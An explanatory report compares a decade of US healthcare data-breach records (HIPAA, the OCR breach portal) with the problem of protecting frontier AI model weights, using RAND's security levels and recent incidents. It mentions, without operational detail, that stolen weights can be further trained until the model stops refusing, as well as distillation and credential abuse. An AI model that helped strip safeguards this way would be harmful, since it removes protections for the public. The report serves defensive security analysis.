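# Lessons from a decade of healthcare data breaches for securing AI model weights

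## Background: health records, breach reports and model weights

Since September 2009, US law has required healthcare organisations to report breaches of patient records and the government to publish the larger ones. Ignatovski (2026), in *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, counted 6,612 breaches on the public register by the end of 2025, which makes healthcare one of the best-documented sectors for security failure. Outsiders also want to copy the model weights held by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and no public register of comparable length exists for attacks on them.

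Healthcare is therefore a natural place to look for evidence about which security controls and reporting rules work. That evidence may also mislead, because patient files and model weights differ in ways that could matter a great deal. No published study appears to compare the two directly, so applying even a solid healthcare finding to AI developers requires inference.

### HIPAA and the breach register

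The main US law on the privacy of health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers protected health information (PHI), meaning health data that someone could link to a particular person, but only when certain organisations hold it. HIPAA covers a diagnosis in a hospital's files but generally not the same diagnosis in a life insurer's files, because the law gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) no authority over life insurers or employers (HHS, 2002).

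HIPAA mainly regulates covered entities, which are healthcare providers, health plans, and the clearinghouses that convert health data into standard electronic formats. A provider counts only if it sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims, so a doctor who works entirely on paper can fall outside the law. Health plans include private insurers and government programmes such as Medicare.

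A business associate is an outside person or firm that handles PHI for a covered entity. Ignatovski's examples include cloud hosting, billing and data analytics companies. The covered entity must have a written contract with each business associate, and since a 2013 rule change HHS has been able to hold business associates directly liable too. Covered entities and business associates must also adopt security safeguards. HHS notes that anyone who is neither does not have to comply. HIPAA therefore applies to an AI developer only where it handles patient data for a covered entity or business associate, and its requirements cover the patient data.

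Congress added a duty to disclose breaches in February 2009 through the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of that year's economic stimulus law. A covered entity must notify each affected person and the Secretary of HHS, and in larger cases the news media. A business associate must notify the covered entity. The Act also requires the Secretary to post a list of the larger breaches online, as HHS explained that August in the Federal Register's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009).

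The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires a covered entity to notify the Secretary immediately if a breach affects "500 or more" people, but the public list covers breaches affecting "more than 500". HHS uses 500 or more for both.

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at HHS runs the register, which most people call the OCR breach portal. Wilder noted in *List of Reported Breaches Affecting 500 or More Individuals is Now Available* that the office first posted the list in early 2010, on the day it began enforcing the notification rule. It listed 36 breaches, according to HealthExec's *HHS publicly posts list of data breach notifications*, and the largest affected 500,000 people at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Tennessee.

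Each row gives the organisation's name and state, the number of people affected, a date, the type of breach and where the information was held. For example, a 2024 copy of HHS's *Cases Currently Under Investigation* page lists Change Healthcare, a business associate in Minnesota, with 100 million people affected, the breach type "Hacking/IT Incident" and the location "Network Server". These categories are useful but too broad to show how the intruder got in or which control might have stopped the attack. Some entries include a short written description, and OCR investigates every breach of this size, so more detail sometimes comes out later.

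HHS's definition of a breach also determines what the register leaves out. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 defines a breach as any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. An organisation must presume that an unauthorised access was a breach unless its own risk assessment shows a low probability of compromise. The definition excludes some honest mistakes, such as an employee opening the wrong file in good faith. The duty to notify applies only to "unsecured" PHI, which excludes data encrypted to the department's standard, so the theft of a properly encrypted laptop may not appear in the register.

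The public list also omits breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, which covered entities report to HHS once a year. For 2024, HHS received 74,299 reports of these small breaches and 663 of larger ones, so the list leaves out about 99% of the year's reported incidents. But the small breaches affected only about 341,000 people, while the larger ones affected some 243 million. The list is therefore close to a complete record of the serious failures that organisations noticed and reported.

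### Model weights and why someone would steal them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives good outputs on a vast body of data. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them, along with the architecture and enough computing power, can run the model.

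Model weights are worth stealing partly because they are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation whose study of weight security is the standard starting point, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both figures are now old, but building an equivalent model still takes much more than running a stolen one. A rival needs the data, the computing power and the developer's accumulated know-how to build one, while a thief who has the weights needs the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

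The other reason is control. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can screen requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't recall the copy. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so whoever holds them can train the model further until it stops refusing.

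RAND's study covered the protection of model weights but not of architecture, training data or source code. It concentrated on weights because they matter most and are easier to defend, since the files are large and most people who work with a model don't need to read the weights directly. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information that an engineer can memorize, and many staff need to know it, so RAND considers it harder to protect. Training data often comes from public web pages or commercial data sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Source code has value of its own, but a thief who steals only the code does not get a trained model.

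Most customers use a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests and receive answers while the weights stay with the developer. Attackers can abuse an API too, for instance by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training an imitation on them (distillation). Criminals also steal customers' access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a wave of "LLMJacking", in which hackers use an organisation's stolen credentials to run AI models at its expense. Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and about $1 million in total at some victims before they cut off access. Victims can stop these losses by revoking the credentials, but that would not stop a thief from using stolen weights.

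### RAND's five security levels

RAND built a scale to rate how well an organisation protects its model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, ranging from password guessing to bribery and military takeover, and estimated how feasible each was for five grades of attacker. A system at a given security level (SL) can probably withstand the corresponding grade of attacker, and each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

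SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, meaning hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who launch untargeted attacks. It uses ordinary measures such as access logs, commercial security products and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

SL2 is meant to stop professionals looking for an easy target, such as capable individual hackers making a moderate effort and skilled groups for whom the victim is not a priority. An organisation at SL2 encrypts its weights whenever it moves them, brings in outsiders to test its defences, and keeps the weights only on servers, never on staff laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

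RAND's SL3 is meant to defend against organised criminals and insiders, including the world's best-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups these different attackers together because a robust defence against any of them costs roughly the same. The main measures are to keep the weights in a few closely controlled places, reduce the number of people who can access them, and require those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy.

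SL4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of leading state hackers, including many intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 a year. At this level RAND no longer trusts ordinary software at critical points. It calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and for confidential computing, which protects the weights even while the model is running. It also calls for four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3.

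SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states. Except when the model is serving users, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND is more cautious here, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

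RAND published the scale in 2024 and expected the measures attached to each level to need correction over time. It designed the levels to fit the voluntary safety frameworks in which AI companies match their security to how dangerous a model might be. The levels rest on the judgement of experts, who disagreed little about SL1 and SL2 but much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody has measured how often organisations at a given level suffer thefts, which is one reason to look at healthcare, a sector that keeps records of its breaches.

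### Known cases of weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with RAND's 2024 count of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their day.

The two statements are compatible because RAND was counting leaks. It had in mind Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, both of which got out through people who had legitimately received a copy. In a theft, an outsider or an employee takes a copy without permission. The result for the developer is much the same, since nobody can recall the weights in either case. Better protection of the developer's own servers might stop a thief, but it does nothing about a partner who already has the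 files.

The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know about never become public. According to RAND, the most persistent intruders usually go undetected for years. Hospitals can miss intruders too, but the law requires them to report any large breach of unsecured records they find, and requires HHS to publish it.

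The closest case to a confirmed theft since December 2025 involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In early October 2026 it disclosed that someone had used internal credentials without authorisation to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that on November 9 Fireworks confirmed the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group, which Greig describes as financially motivated. It also revealed a second breach, in which intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines on October 24.

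This is not a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. The models in the affected accounts belonged to Fireworks's customers, and the phrase "incomplete models" leaves open whether the intruders took any model that could run. Some of the models Fireworks hosts would not be worth stealing, because anyone can already download their weights. The software company Notion, for example, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. For the customers' datasets and credentials, the incident closely resembles a healthcare breach, including the second group of intruders' entry through an outside vendor.

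## What the US healthcare breach reports show, 2009 to 2025

Two recent studies cover almost the whole life of the OCR breach portal. In *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025) studied how much ransomware contributed to the breaches that organisations reported from October 2009 to October 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until the victim pays. After removing duplicates and incomplete entries, they had 6,468 breaches. OCR files ransomware under hacking, so they read the case descriptions for signs of it, such as a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency payment or the name of a known criminal group. Where OCR had not finished investigating, they searched the web.

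Ignatovski's study of 6,612 breaches up to December 2025 mainly tracks the role of vendors, but it also measures overall trends using OCR's categories.

Both studies sort breaches by the year they were reported, which can be well after the break-in. These figures from Jiang and colleagues cover selected years, and the hacking column includes ransomware.

| Year | Large breaches | Hacking | Ransomware | People affected |
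|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 216 | 4% | 0% | 6.1 million |
| 2015 | 269 | 20% | 1% | 112.5 million |
| 2016 | 328 | 35% | 9% | 16.7 million |
| 2019 | 511 | 61% | 14% | 45.0 million |
| 2021 | 715 | 77% | 31% | 60.2 million |
| 2023 | 745 | 81% | 22% | 166.5 million |
| 2024 (to October) | 566 | 81% | 11% | 170.0 million |

### From stolen laptops to hacked servers

Theft caused 135 of the 199 large healthcare breaches that Ignatovski counts for 2010 (67.8%), and hacking caused eight. In 2024 theft caused 10 of 535 breaches (under 2%), and hacking caused 81%. The number of thefts fell by more than 90%, so theft's share did not shrink only because other breaches increased.

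Ignatovski estimates that the odds of a breach being a hack, meaning the ratio of hacking reports to all other reports, rose by 41% a year. There were 8 hacking reports and 191 others in 2010, compared with 603 and 138 in 2023. The odds that the data was on a network server rose by 29% a year.

The change matters because a laptop thief has to reach the machine in person and gets only the data on it, while a hacker can work from another country and take whatever a server holds. In HHS figures for breaches that occurred in 2024, the 16 thefts affected an average of about 3,400 people each, and the 534 hacking incidents about 452,000 each. The attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare accounts for most of the hacking average, but without it the average is still about 93,000.

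Some physical breaches were large. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics* includes among the largest cases a 2011 loss of data on 4.9 million people by the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, and a 2013 theft from Advocate Health that affected 4 million. The size of a breach depends on how much data is stored in one place, and by the 2020s most of the data was on servers.

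The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, attributes the fall in reported thefts and losses to digital records, better tracking of devices, cloud storage and widespread encryption. Thefts of properly encrypted laptops don't have to be reported, so some probably still happen but no longer expose any data. Patients are just as well off, but we can't tell from the register whether fewer laptops are being stolen or more of them are protected.

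Better detection may also explain part of the rise in hacking. The HIPAA Journal notes that many of the hacks between 2014 and 2018 went undetected for months or years, so the low early counts could partly reflect missed intrusions. It still describes the increase in attacks as massive. OCR's hacking category also includes other IT incidents, so not every entry is a break-in.

The later years of the register are more useful to AI developers. RAND's second security level keeps weights on servers and off staff laptops, so a developer that meets it has closed the main route for healthcare breaches in 2010. Its remaining problem is hacking, which has been the leading cause of healthcare breaches since about 2017. This is an inference from where the files are stored, as neither study looked at AI companies.

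### Why the studies' totals differ

Jiang and colleagues count 732.5 million people affected. Ignatovski counts 637.8 million, even though that study runs 14 months longer.

Change Healthcare explains most of the gap. Jiang and colleagues include it at 100 million people, OCR's figure at the time. Ignatovski's data almost certainly leave it out, though the study does not mention the omission. The standard deviation of breach sizes in those data is about 1.10 million across 6,612 breaches, and a single breach of 100 million would push it above 1.2 million even if all the others were the same size. Without Change Healthcare, the total from Jiang and colleagues drops to 632.5 million, close to Ignatovski's.

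The portal's layout suggests how such a large case could be missed. According to The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Data Breach Portal Update Highlights Breaches Under Investigation*, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) lists open cases from the last 24 months on the front page and moves closed or older cases to an archive. An October 2024 copy of OCR's *Breach Portal* lists Change Healthcare among the open cases. OCR also offers a full download, but a researcher who used only the archive would miss every recent case still under investigation.

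Ignatovski's yearly counts fit that explanation. They nearly match those of Jiang and colleagues up to 2023 (741 against 745 that year), then drop to 535 for 2024 and 178 for 2025. OCR received 742 large reports in 2024, according to HHS, and 772 in 2025, according to The HIPAA Journal. Ignatovski attributes the low 2025 count to delays in reporting and posting. Delay can't easily explain the low 2024 count, because Jiang and colleagues had already found 566 breaches by October 2024.

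The fullest count comes from The HIPAA Journal, which used OCR data from October 2026 and included open and closed cases.

| Source | Period | Breaches | People affected | Change Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Oct 2009 to Oct 2024 | 6,468 | 732.5 million | 100 million |
| Ignatovski | Oct 2009 to Dec 2025 | 6,612 | 637.8 million | Apparently absent |
| The HIPAA Journal | Oct 2009 to Dec 2025 | 7,418 | 1,013.1 million | 192.7 million |

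The last total is almost three times the US population, because the register counts people once for each breach that affects them. It will also keep changing. TechTarget reported a little over 35 million people affected in 2025 while OCR was still posting that year's reports, and the figure has since reached about 139 million. Much of the increase came from Conduent, a company that does back-office work for insurers and government agencies. Conduent first reported 42,616 people and later raised the number to 62.2 million, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*.

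Hacking makes up 81% of 2024 breaches in both studies, so the missing cases have little effect on the trends in breach type. But they do affect the figures on how unevenly harm is distributed, because the largest breaches take longest to investigate and so are more likely to be missing.

### A few breaches account for most of the people affected

The average breach in Ignatovski's data affected 96,461 people, but the median breach affected only 3,790, and a quarter affected fewer than 1,250. The average is so much higher because the largest 1% of breaches, 67 in total, account for 55.5% of all the people affected. Ignatovski also reports a Gini coefficient of 0.926, a measure of inequality on which 0 means every breach is the same size and 1 means a single breach accounts for everyone affected.

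These figures leave out Change Healthcare, so the true concentration is higher. In The HIPAA Journal's list of 7,418 breaches, three account for about a third of all people affected: Change Healthcare, the insurer Anthem (78.8 million people in 2015) and Conduent. The 72 largest breaches up to 2025, just under 1% of the total, account for about 65%.

Other sectors have the same pattern. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 1,969 breaches across all US sectors in the first half of 2026, affecting at least 343 million people. A single breach, at the company that runs the Canvas teaching platform, affected nearly 80% of those people.

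The main reason is that some organisations hold other organisations' data. A hospital has records on its own patients, while a claims processor or a national insurer has records on tens of millions of people. Of the 67 largest breaches Ignatovski examined, 43 involved a business associate. An intruder may need no more skill to get into a company like that than into a clinic, and would get far more records.

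The yearly totals are a poor guide to how secure the sector is, because a single breach can account for most of the people affected in a year. The Anthem breach accounted for 70% of the people affected in 2015. In 2016 there were more breaches, but they affected less than a sixth as many people. Organisations also reported more breaches in 2025 than in 2024, yet the number of people affected fell by about half, because the 2024 total included the Change Healthcare breach.

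The best-known finding about ransomware also depends heavily on one breach. Jiang and colleagues found that ransomware caused 11% of the breaches reported in 2024 but 69% of the records affected. Without the Change Healthcare breach, the 69% falls to about 24%. With that breach counted at its current size of 192.7 million records, it rises to about 80%. Because one breach moves the share by more than 50 percentage points, the 2024 figure is a poor guide to ransomware in general. The share was steadier from 2020 to 2023, when ransomware accounted for between 44% and 51% of records each year.

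The fall in ransomware's share of breaches, from 31% in 2021 to 11% in 2024, is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers had to rely on web searches for most of the 2023 and 2024 cases and victims don't always call an attack ransomware. Conduent, for example, described the attack on it as a security incident that caused an outage, though a ransomware group claimed responsibility.

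Model weights resemble the pooled records of a company like Change Healthcare more than a clinic's files, because one successful copy takes the whole model. If that inference is right, the very large breaches are the closest comparison, but only three affected more than 50 million people.

### What the register leaves out

The small breaches that the public list omits are mostly of a different kind from the large ones. HHS classed 94% of the small breaches in 2024 as unauthorised access or disclosure, and only 1% as hacks. The 94% includes letters sent to the wrong patient and employees looking up the records of relatives and colleagues. Among the large breaches, unauthorised access or disclosure made up 16%. Staff curiosity and clerical error are by far the most common problems, though they would seem minor to someone who read only the public list.

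The register also omits intrusions that nobody noticed. This gap matters most for the comparison with AI, because a state agency that stole model weights would have strong reasons to stay hidden.

The opposite error also occurs, because organisations must presume a breach when in doubt, so an entry does not prove that anybody copied anything. Anne Arundel Dermatology could not tell which records its intruders had viewed, so it wrote to all 1.9 million people whose data might have been exposed. Blue Shield of California appears with 4.7 million because code on its websites passed members' data to Google's advertising service, and The HIPAA Journal found no indication that any criminal had obtained it. The breach counts don't show whether a complete copy of the data got out, which is the first thing anyone would want to know about a theft of model weights.

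The register also does not record how many organisations could have had a breach, or how much health data was on networked computers. Both grew between 2010 and 2023, while reports of large breaches more than tripled, so the register alone cannot show whether a typical hospital became more likely to have a breach.

Researchers can fill this gap for some groups by adding other data. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, matched the portal against financial records for California hospitals from 2012 to 2016. Across 2,610 hospital-years (one hospital observed for one year), they found 31 with a reported breach, or about 1.2% a year. A risk estimate needs this kind of rate, though this one is old and rough. The study left out hospitals with breaches in 2010 and 2011, and it had to match hospitals by name because the portal has no standard identifier for them.

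AI has the reverse problem, because frontier developers are few enough to list but there is no public count of the intrusions they have suffered.

### Why the reports can't isolate the effect of one control

The portal's most serious gap for this comparison is that it has no information about organisations that did not have a breach. Researchers need that information to know whether a control works, because they have to compare how often breaches happen with and without the control.

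Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hospitals had breaches, and investigators find that 80 of those 100 had no multi-factor authentication (MFA). Whether this is evidence for MFA depends on how many of the 1,000 hospitals have it. If 800 have no MFA, then 10% of the hospitals without it had a breach (80 of 800), and so did 10% of those with it (20 of 200). If only 400 have no MFA, then 20% of the hospitals without it had a breach (80 of 400), compared with about 3% of those with it (20 of 600), so hospitals without MFA had breaches at six times the rate.

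HHS's published evidence on MFA comes from organisations that had breaches. In its 2024 investigations, HHS often found that an organisation had adopted MFA, or something similar, only after an attacker had used a stolen password. MFA for remote access is also among the most common steps that organisations report taking after a breach. This is good evidence that attackers get in with stolen passwords, and it is reasonable to think that MFA would have stopped some of them. It can't show how many, because HHS does not publish how many hospitals without MFA avoided a breach. Also, if breaches lead organisations to buy better security, a survey taken afterwards will find the best controls at the organisations that had breaches.

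Even data on hospitals with and without breaches would not settle the matter, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the California data, Lee and Choi found that the hospitals with breaches spent about three times as much on IT equipment and services as the others ($32.4 million against $10.8 million) and almost four times as much on IT staff. Hospital size is a more likely explanation for this than IT spending causing breaches. The hospitals with breaches had 349 beds on average against 225, and 61% were teaching hospitals against 7%. Lee and Choi point out that a larger hospital has more devices, more staff and more ways in. Relative to total assets, the two groups' IT capital spending was similar, at 4.7% and 4.3%.

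A study could adjust for size, but to judge a security control it would also need to know which controls each hospital had, and the portal doesn't record them. Ignatovski lists the lack of data on security controls, size and revenue as a limitation of the study and therefore treats its trends as descriptive. Similarly, *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* notes that data on staff training, budgets and security expertise might have improved its predictions.

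The entries also give little detail about causes. An organisation can choose only one type of breach and one main location when it files, so an attack that began with a phishing email and ended on a server is recorded under only one of the two. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that the public record was not enough to determine the cause of one in three breaches across all sectors in early 2026.

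Unlike the totals, a detailed account of a breach published by OCR or the victim can show the step at which a particular control would have stopped the intruder. Readers still can't tell whether the intruder would then have given up or found another way in, and a determined attacker is more likely to keep looking.

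## Two views on whether healthcare is a useful guide for AI developers

What AI developers can learn from healthcare breaches depends largely on who is trying to steal their model weights. Hospitals' experience is directly useful if the thieves are mostly criminals who move on when a stolen password doesn't work, but it could give developers false confidence if the thieves work for a foreign intelligence service with years to spend.

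People who work on AI security disagree about which threat matters more. Some think developers should fix ordinary weaknesses first, which would make healthcare a good guide. Others think state hackers are the main problem, which would make it a poor one. Both groups were writing about AI companies, not hospitals, so these conclusions about healthcare are inferences from their arguments.

### The basics-first view

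One view is that healthcare is a useful guide because most organisations lose data through ordinary failures, such as stolen passwords, too many people having access, or vendors with weak security. On this view, AI developers also have passwords, staff and vendors, so they should fix these problems before they build exotic defences.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argues that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices. He says many of the important controls, such as layered defences, access controls and continuous monitoring, are the same as in any other field. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies would have to pay for any further security measures, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

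RAND has no such interest, and its experts agreed with much of it. They differed on many things, but they overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations matter. At SL2, RAND considers blind spots the biggest concern, and it lists email security, password policies and MFA among the things an organisation must enforce correctly everywhere.

In 2024 RAND also listed eight urgent priorities that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted, and judged that most were feasible within about a year. A hospital's security office would recognise four of them: keeping copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, running a programme to catch insider threats, and using several layers of defence in case one fails. Three others were writing a security plan centred on weight theft, making it hard to copy the weights through the software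 that reads them, and hiring outside experts to attack the developer's systems as real adversaries would. Only the eighth, confidential computing, relied on technology that was not ready at the time.

Much of RAND's scale is also based on US government guidance for organisations of every kind. Each level from SL1 to SL4 requires a higher grade on a federal model for "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting those already inside. SL3 adds the security rules that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for contractors handling sensitive government information. Even the draft standard for SL5 consists of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

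The known security failures at AI companies also look ordinary. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (Bearman, 2026), published in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) newsletter *The Attack Surface*, lists several at Anthropic. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A month earlier, a misconfigured content system had revealed information about the same model, and Anthropic had mistakenly published the source code of its Claude Code product. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts. A hospital security officer would recognise all of these failures, although none of the reports mentions stolen weights.

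Companies with far more security expertise than a hospital have been breached the same way. In 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$ stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by deceiving people and did not need advanced hacking tools, as Jeffrey Ladish recounts in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. RAND cites a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

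The obvious weakness in this evidence is that it covers only attackers who were caught or who announced themselves. Developers may also have dealt with many of the basics already. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to research know-how and finds that the lower levels mostly extend established company practices. RAND adds that most frontier developers might already be following them. If so, developers would have less to learn from hospitals' trouble with passwords.

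### The state-threat view

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different opponent. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers and government specialists. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers would also have a state's infrastructure and the access to other systems that the state had built up over decades.

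The *Security Forecast* from the forecasting project AI 2027 describes RAND's other classes of attacker in similar terms. SL3 is meant to stop a team of about 10 experienced professionals, and SL4 is meant to stop about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The operation that Thiergart and colleagues describe has ten times as many people as the SL4 attacker and up to a hundred times the money.

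They think a state would spend that much because of what a model may soon be able to do. Their main scenario is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose stolen model a thief could use to build better ones. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says developers will probably not reach SL5 before then on the current path.

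Controls also have to be better when a single loss is permanent. A control that stops 95% of attempts would sharply reduce breaches across thousands of hospitals, but a single developer facing 20 independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of losing its weights at least once. These numbers are only illustrative, and repeated attempts by one attacker are not really independent, but the example shows why evidence that a control reduces breaches on average might not reassure a frontier developer.

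Developers are also few and rich. A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, while the California hospitals in Lee and Choi's study that had breaches spent an average of $32.4 million on IT equipment and services. A valuation is not a security budget, but what a hospital could afford is plainly a poor guide to what OpenAI can spend on security.

Money may not be enough, though. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts for *AI Security Priorities*, and concluded that AI developers face state threats no company can handle alone. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations.

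IAPS's 2026 proposals also rely on the government. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* calls on the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and on the National Security Agency (NSA) to help developers detect threats. It also proposes a small pilot to measure the cost of running a model under heavy protection. A 2026 presidential memorandum partly overlaps with these proposals. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, it tells the NSA to work with willing companies, for instance by running joint attack exercises, vetting staff and hardening data centres.

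Bearman wants AI developers to start with their riskiest internal models, protecting them at least well enough to stop routine state operations, which is RAND's SL4. Developers' internal models include their most advanced ones, which they use before releasing them, and versions without safety guardrails, which they keep for research. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, another IAPS report, Acharya and Delaney likewise judge that the industry's current security is probably insufficient against states.

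The argument's weakness is that no theft by a state has been confirmed. It therefore rests on states' motives, what they have done to other targets, and the likelihood that nobody would hear about a successful theft.

### Patient records, training data and weights compared

Much of the disagreement comes down to how alike the stolen goods are.

| | Patient records | Training data | Model weights |
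|---|---|---|---|
| Size | From one clinic's files to records on 192.7 million people | Reportedly more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4 | Terabytes for GPT-4 |
| Legitimate copies | Many, at providers, insurers and their vendors | Often many, since much of it comes from public web pages or data sellers | Few, at the developer and sometimes a close partner |
| Who is harmed | Patients, and the organisation that lost the records | People and companies whose private data it contains, and the developer if the data was exclusive | The developer, and anyone a thief uses the model against |
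| Can the loss be undone? | No for a diagnosis, but people can change passwords and account numbers | No for private data, though much was never secret | No, though a stolen model loses value as better ones appear |
| Likely thief | Criminals after money, and curious staff | Criminals and rival companies | State hackers and rival companies |

The GPT-4 sizes are outside estimates that RAND collected, and RAND calls the training data figure a rumour. The OCR breach portal gives numbers of people rather than bytes, so patient records can't go on the same scale. The entry on copies of weights is based on OpenAI's public statement in October 2023 that it didn't distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That describes one company three years ago,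 and other developers may share their weights more widely.

Training data resembles patient records more than weights do. It can contain private information about people, several organisations may hold it, and even a portion of it is useful to a thief. The healthcare evidence should therefore apply better to training data than to weights.

The last row involves the most guesswork. States also steal personal records. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including sensitive details from security clearance applications. The United States had to withdraw CIA officers from several countries because China could identify spies by comparing the records with lists of diplomats. A large set of health records might interest a state for similar reasons.

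The best evidence of a motive to steal weights is a September 2026 advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that collected billions of tokens of output from American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This shows strong demand for what the weights contain. But the companies got some of it by sending the models questions, which is much easier than breaking into a data centre, so the advisory is weaker evidence that anyone is about to steal the weights.

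### Where frontier developers stand now

The basics-first view has less to offer developers who have already covered more of the basics. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2026 Bearman put them at broadly SL3.

The newest estimate comes from security reviews that the Financial Times cited on December 4, 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper reported that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same reviews placed both below SL3.

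These estimates agree fairly well, but all of them are judgements, and the latest became public through anonymous sources. A company's protections can also vary too much for a single number to describe. Anthropic, for example, has adopted one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run, but the company as a whole may not meet every SL3 requirement.

Both sides can cite the estimate. If the companies are just below SL3, they still lack some ordinary protection against criminals or insiders, which is where healthcare evidence is most relevant. But a developer that closed all those gaps would still be one level short of stopping routine state operations and two levels short of stopping a state's top-priority ones.

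The July break-in at OpenAI also fits both views. Harjas, who wants developers to stop pushing the frontier until they can keep states out, treats it as proof of how easily a state could get in. Someone who wants developers to fix basic security first would see two badly protected employee accounts. Neither interpretation settles how safe the weights were, because RAND's levels rate the system that protects the weights, and an employee's account may not give access to that system.

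### Where the views part

The main dispute is over whether strong attackers use ordinary methods of breaking in. They can, because RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the abilities of the weaker ones. In Operation Aurora, one of RAND's examples, attackers used a targeted phishing campaign to steal trade secrets from Google and other US companies. Ladish says that Chinese hackers obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure of the program's many contractors. Of RAND's 38 ways to get at a model's weights, only eight are probably feasible for states but out of reach for criminals and insiders.

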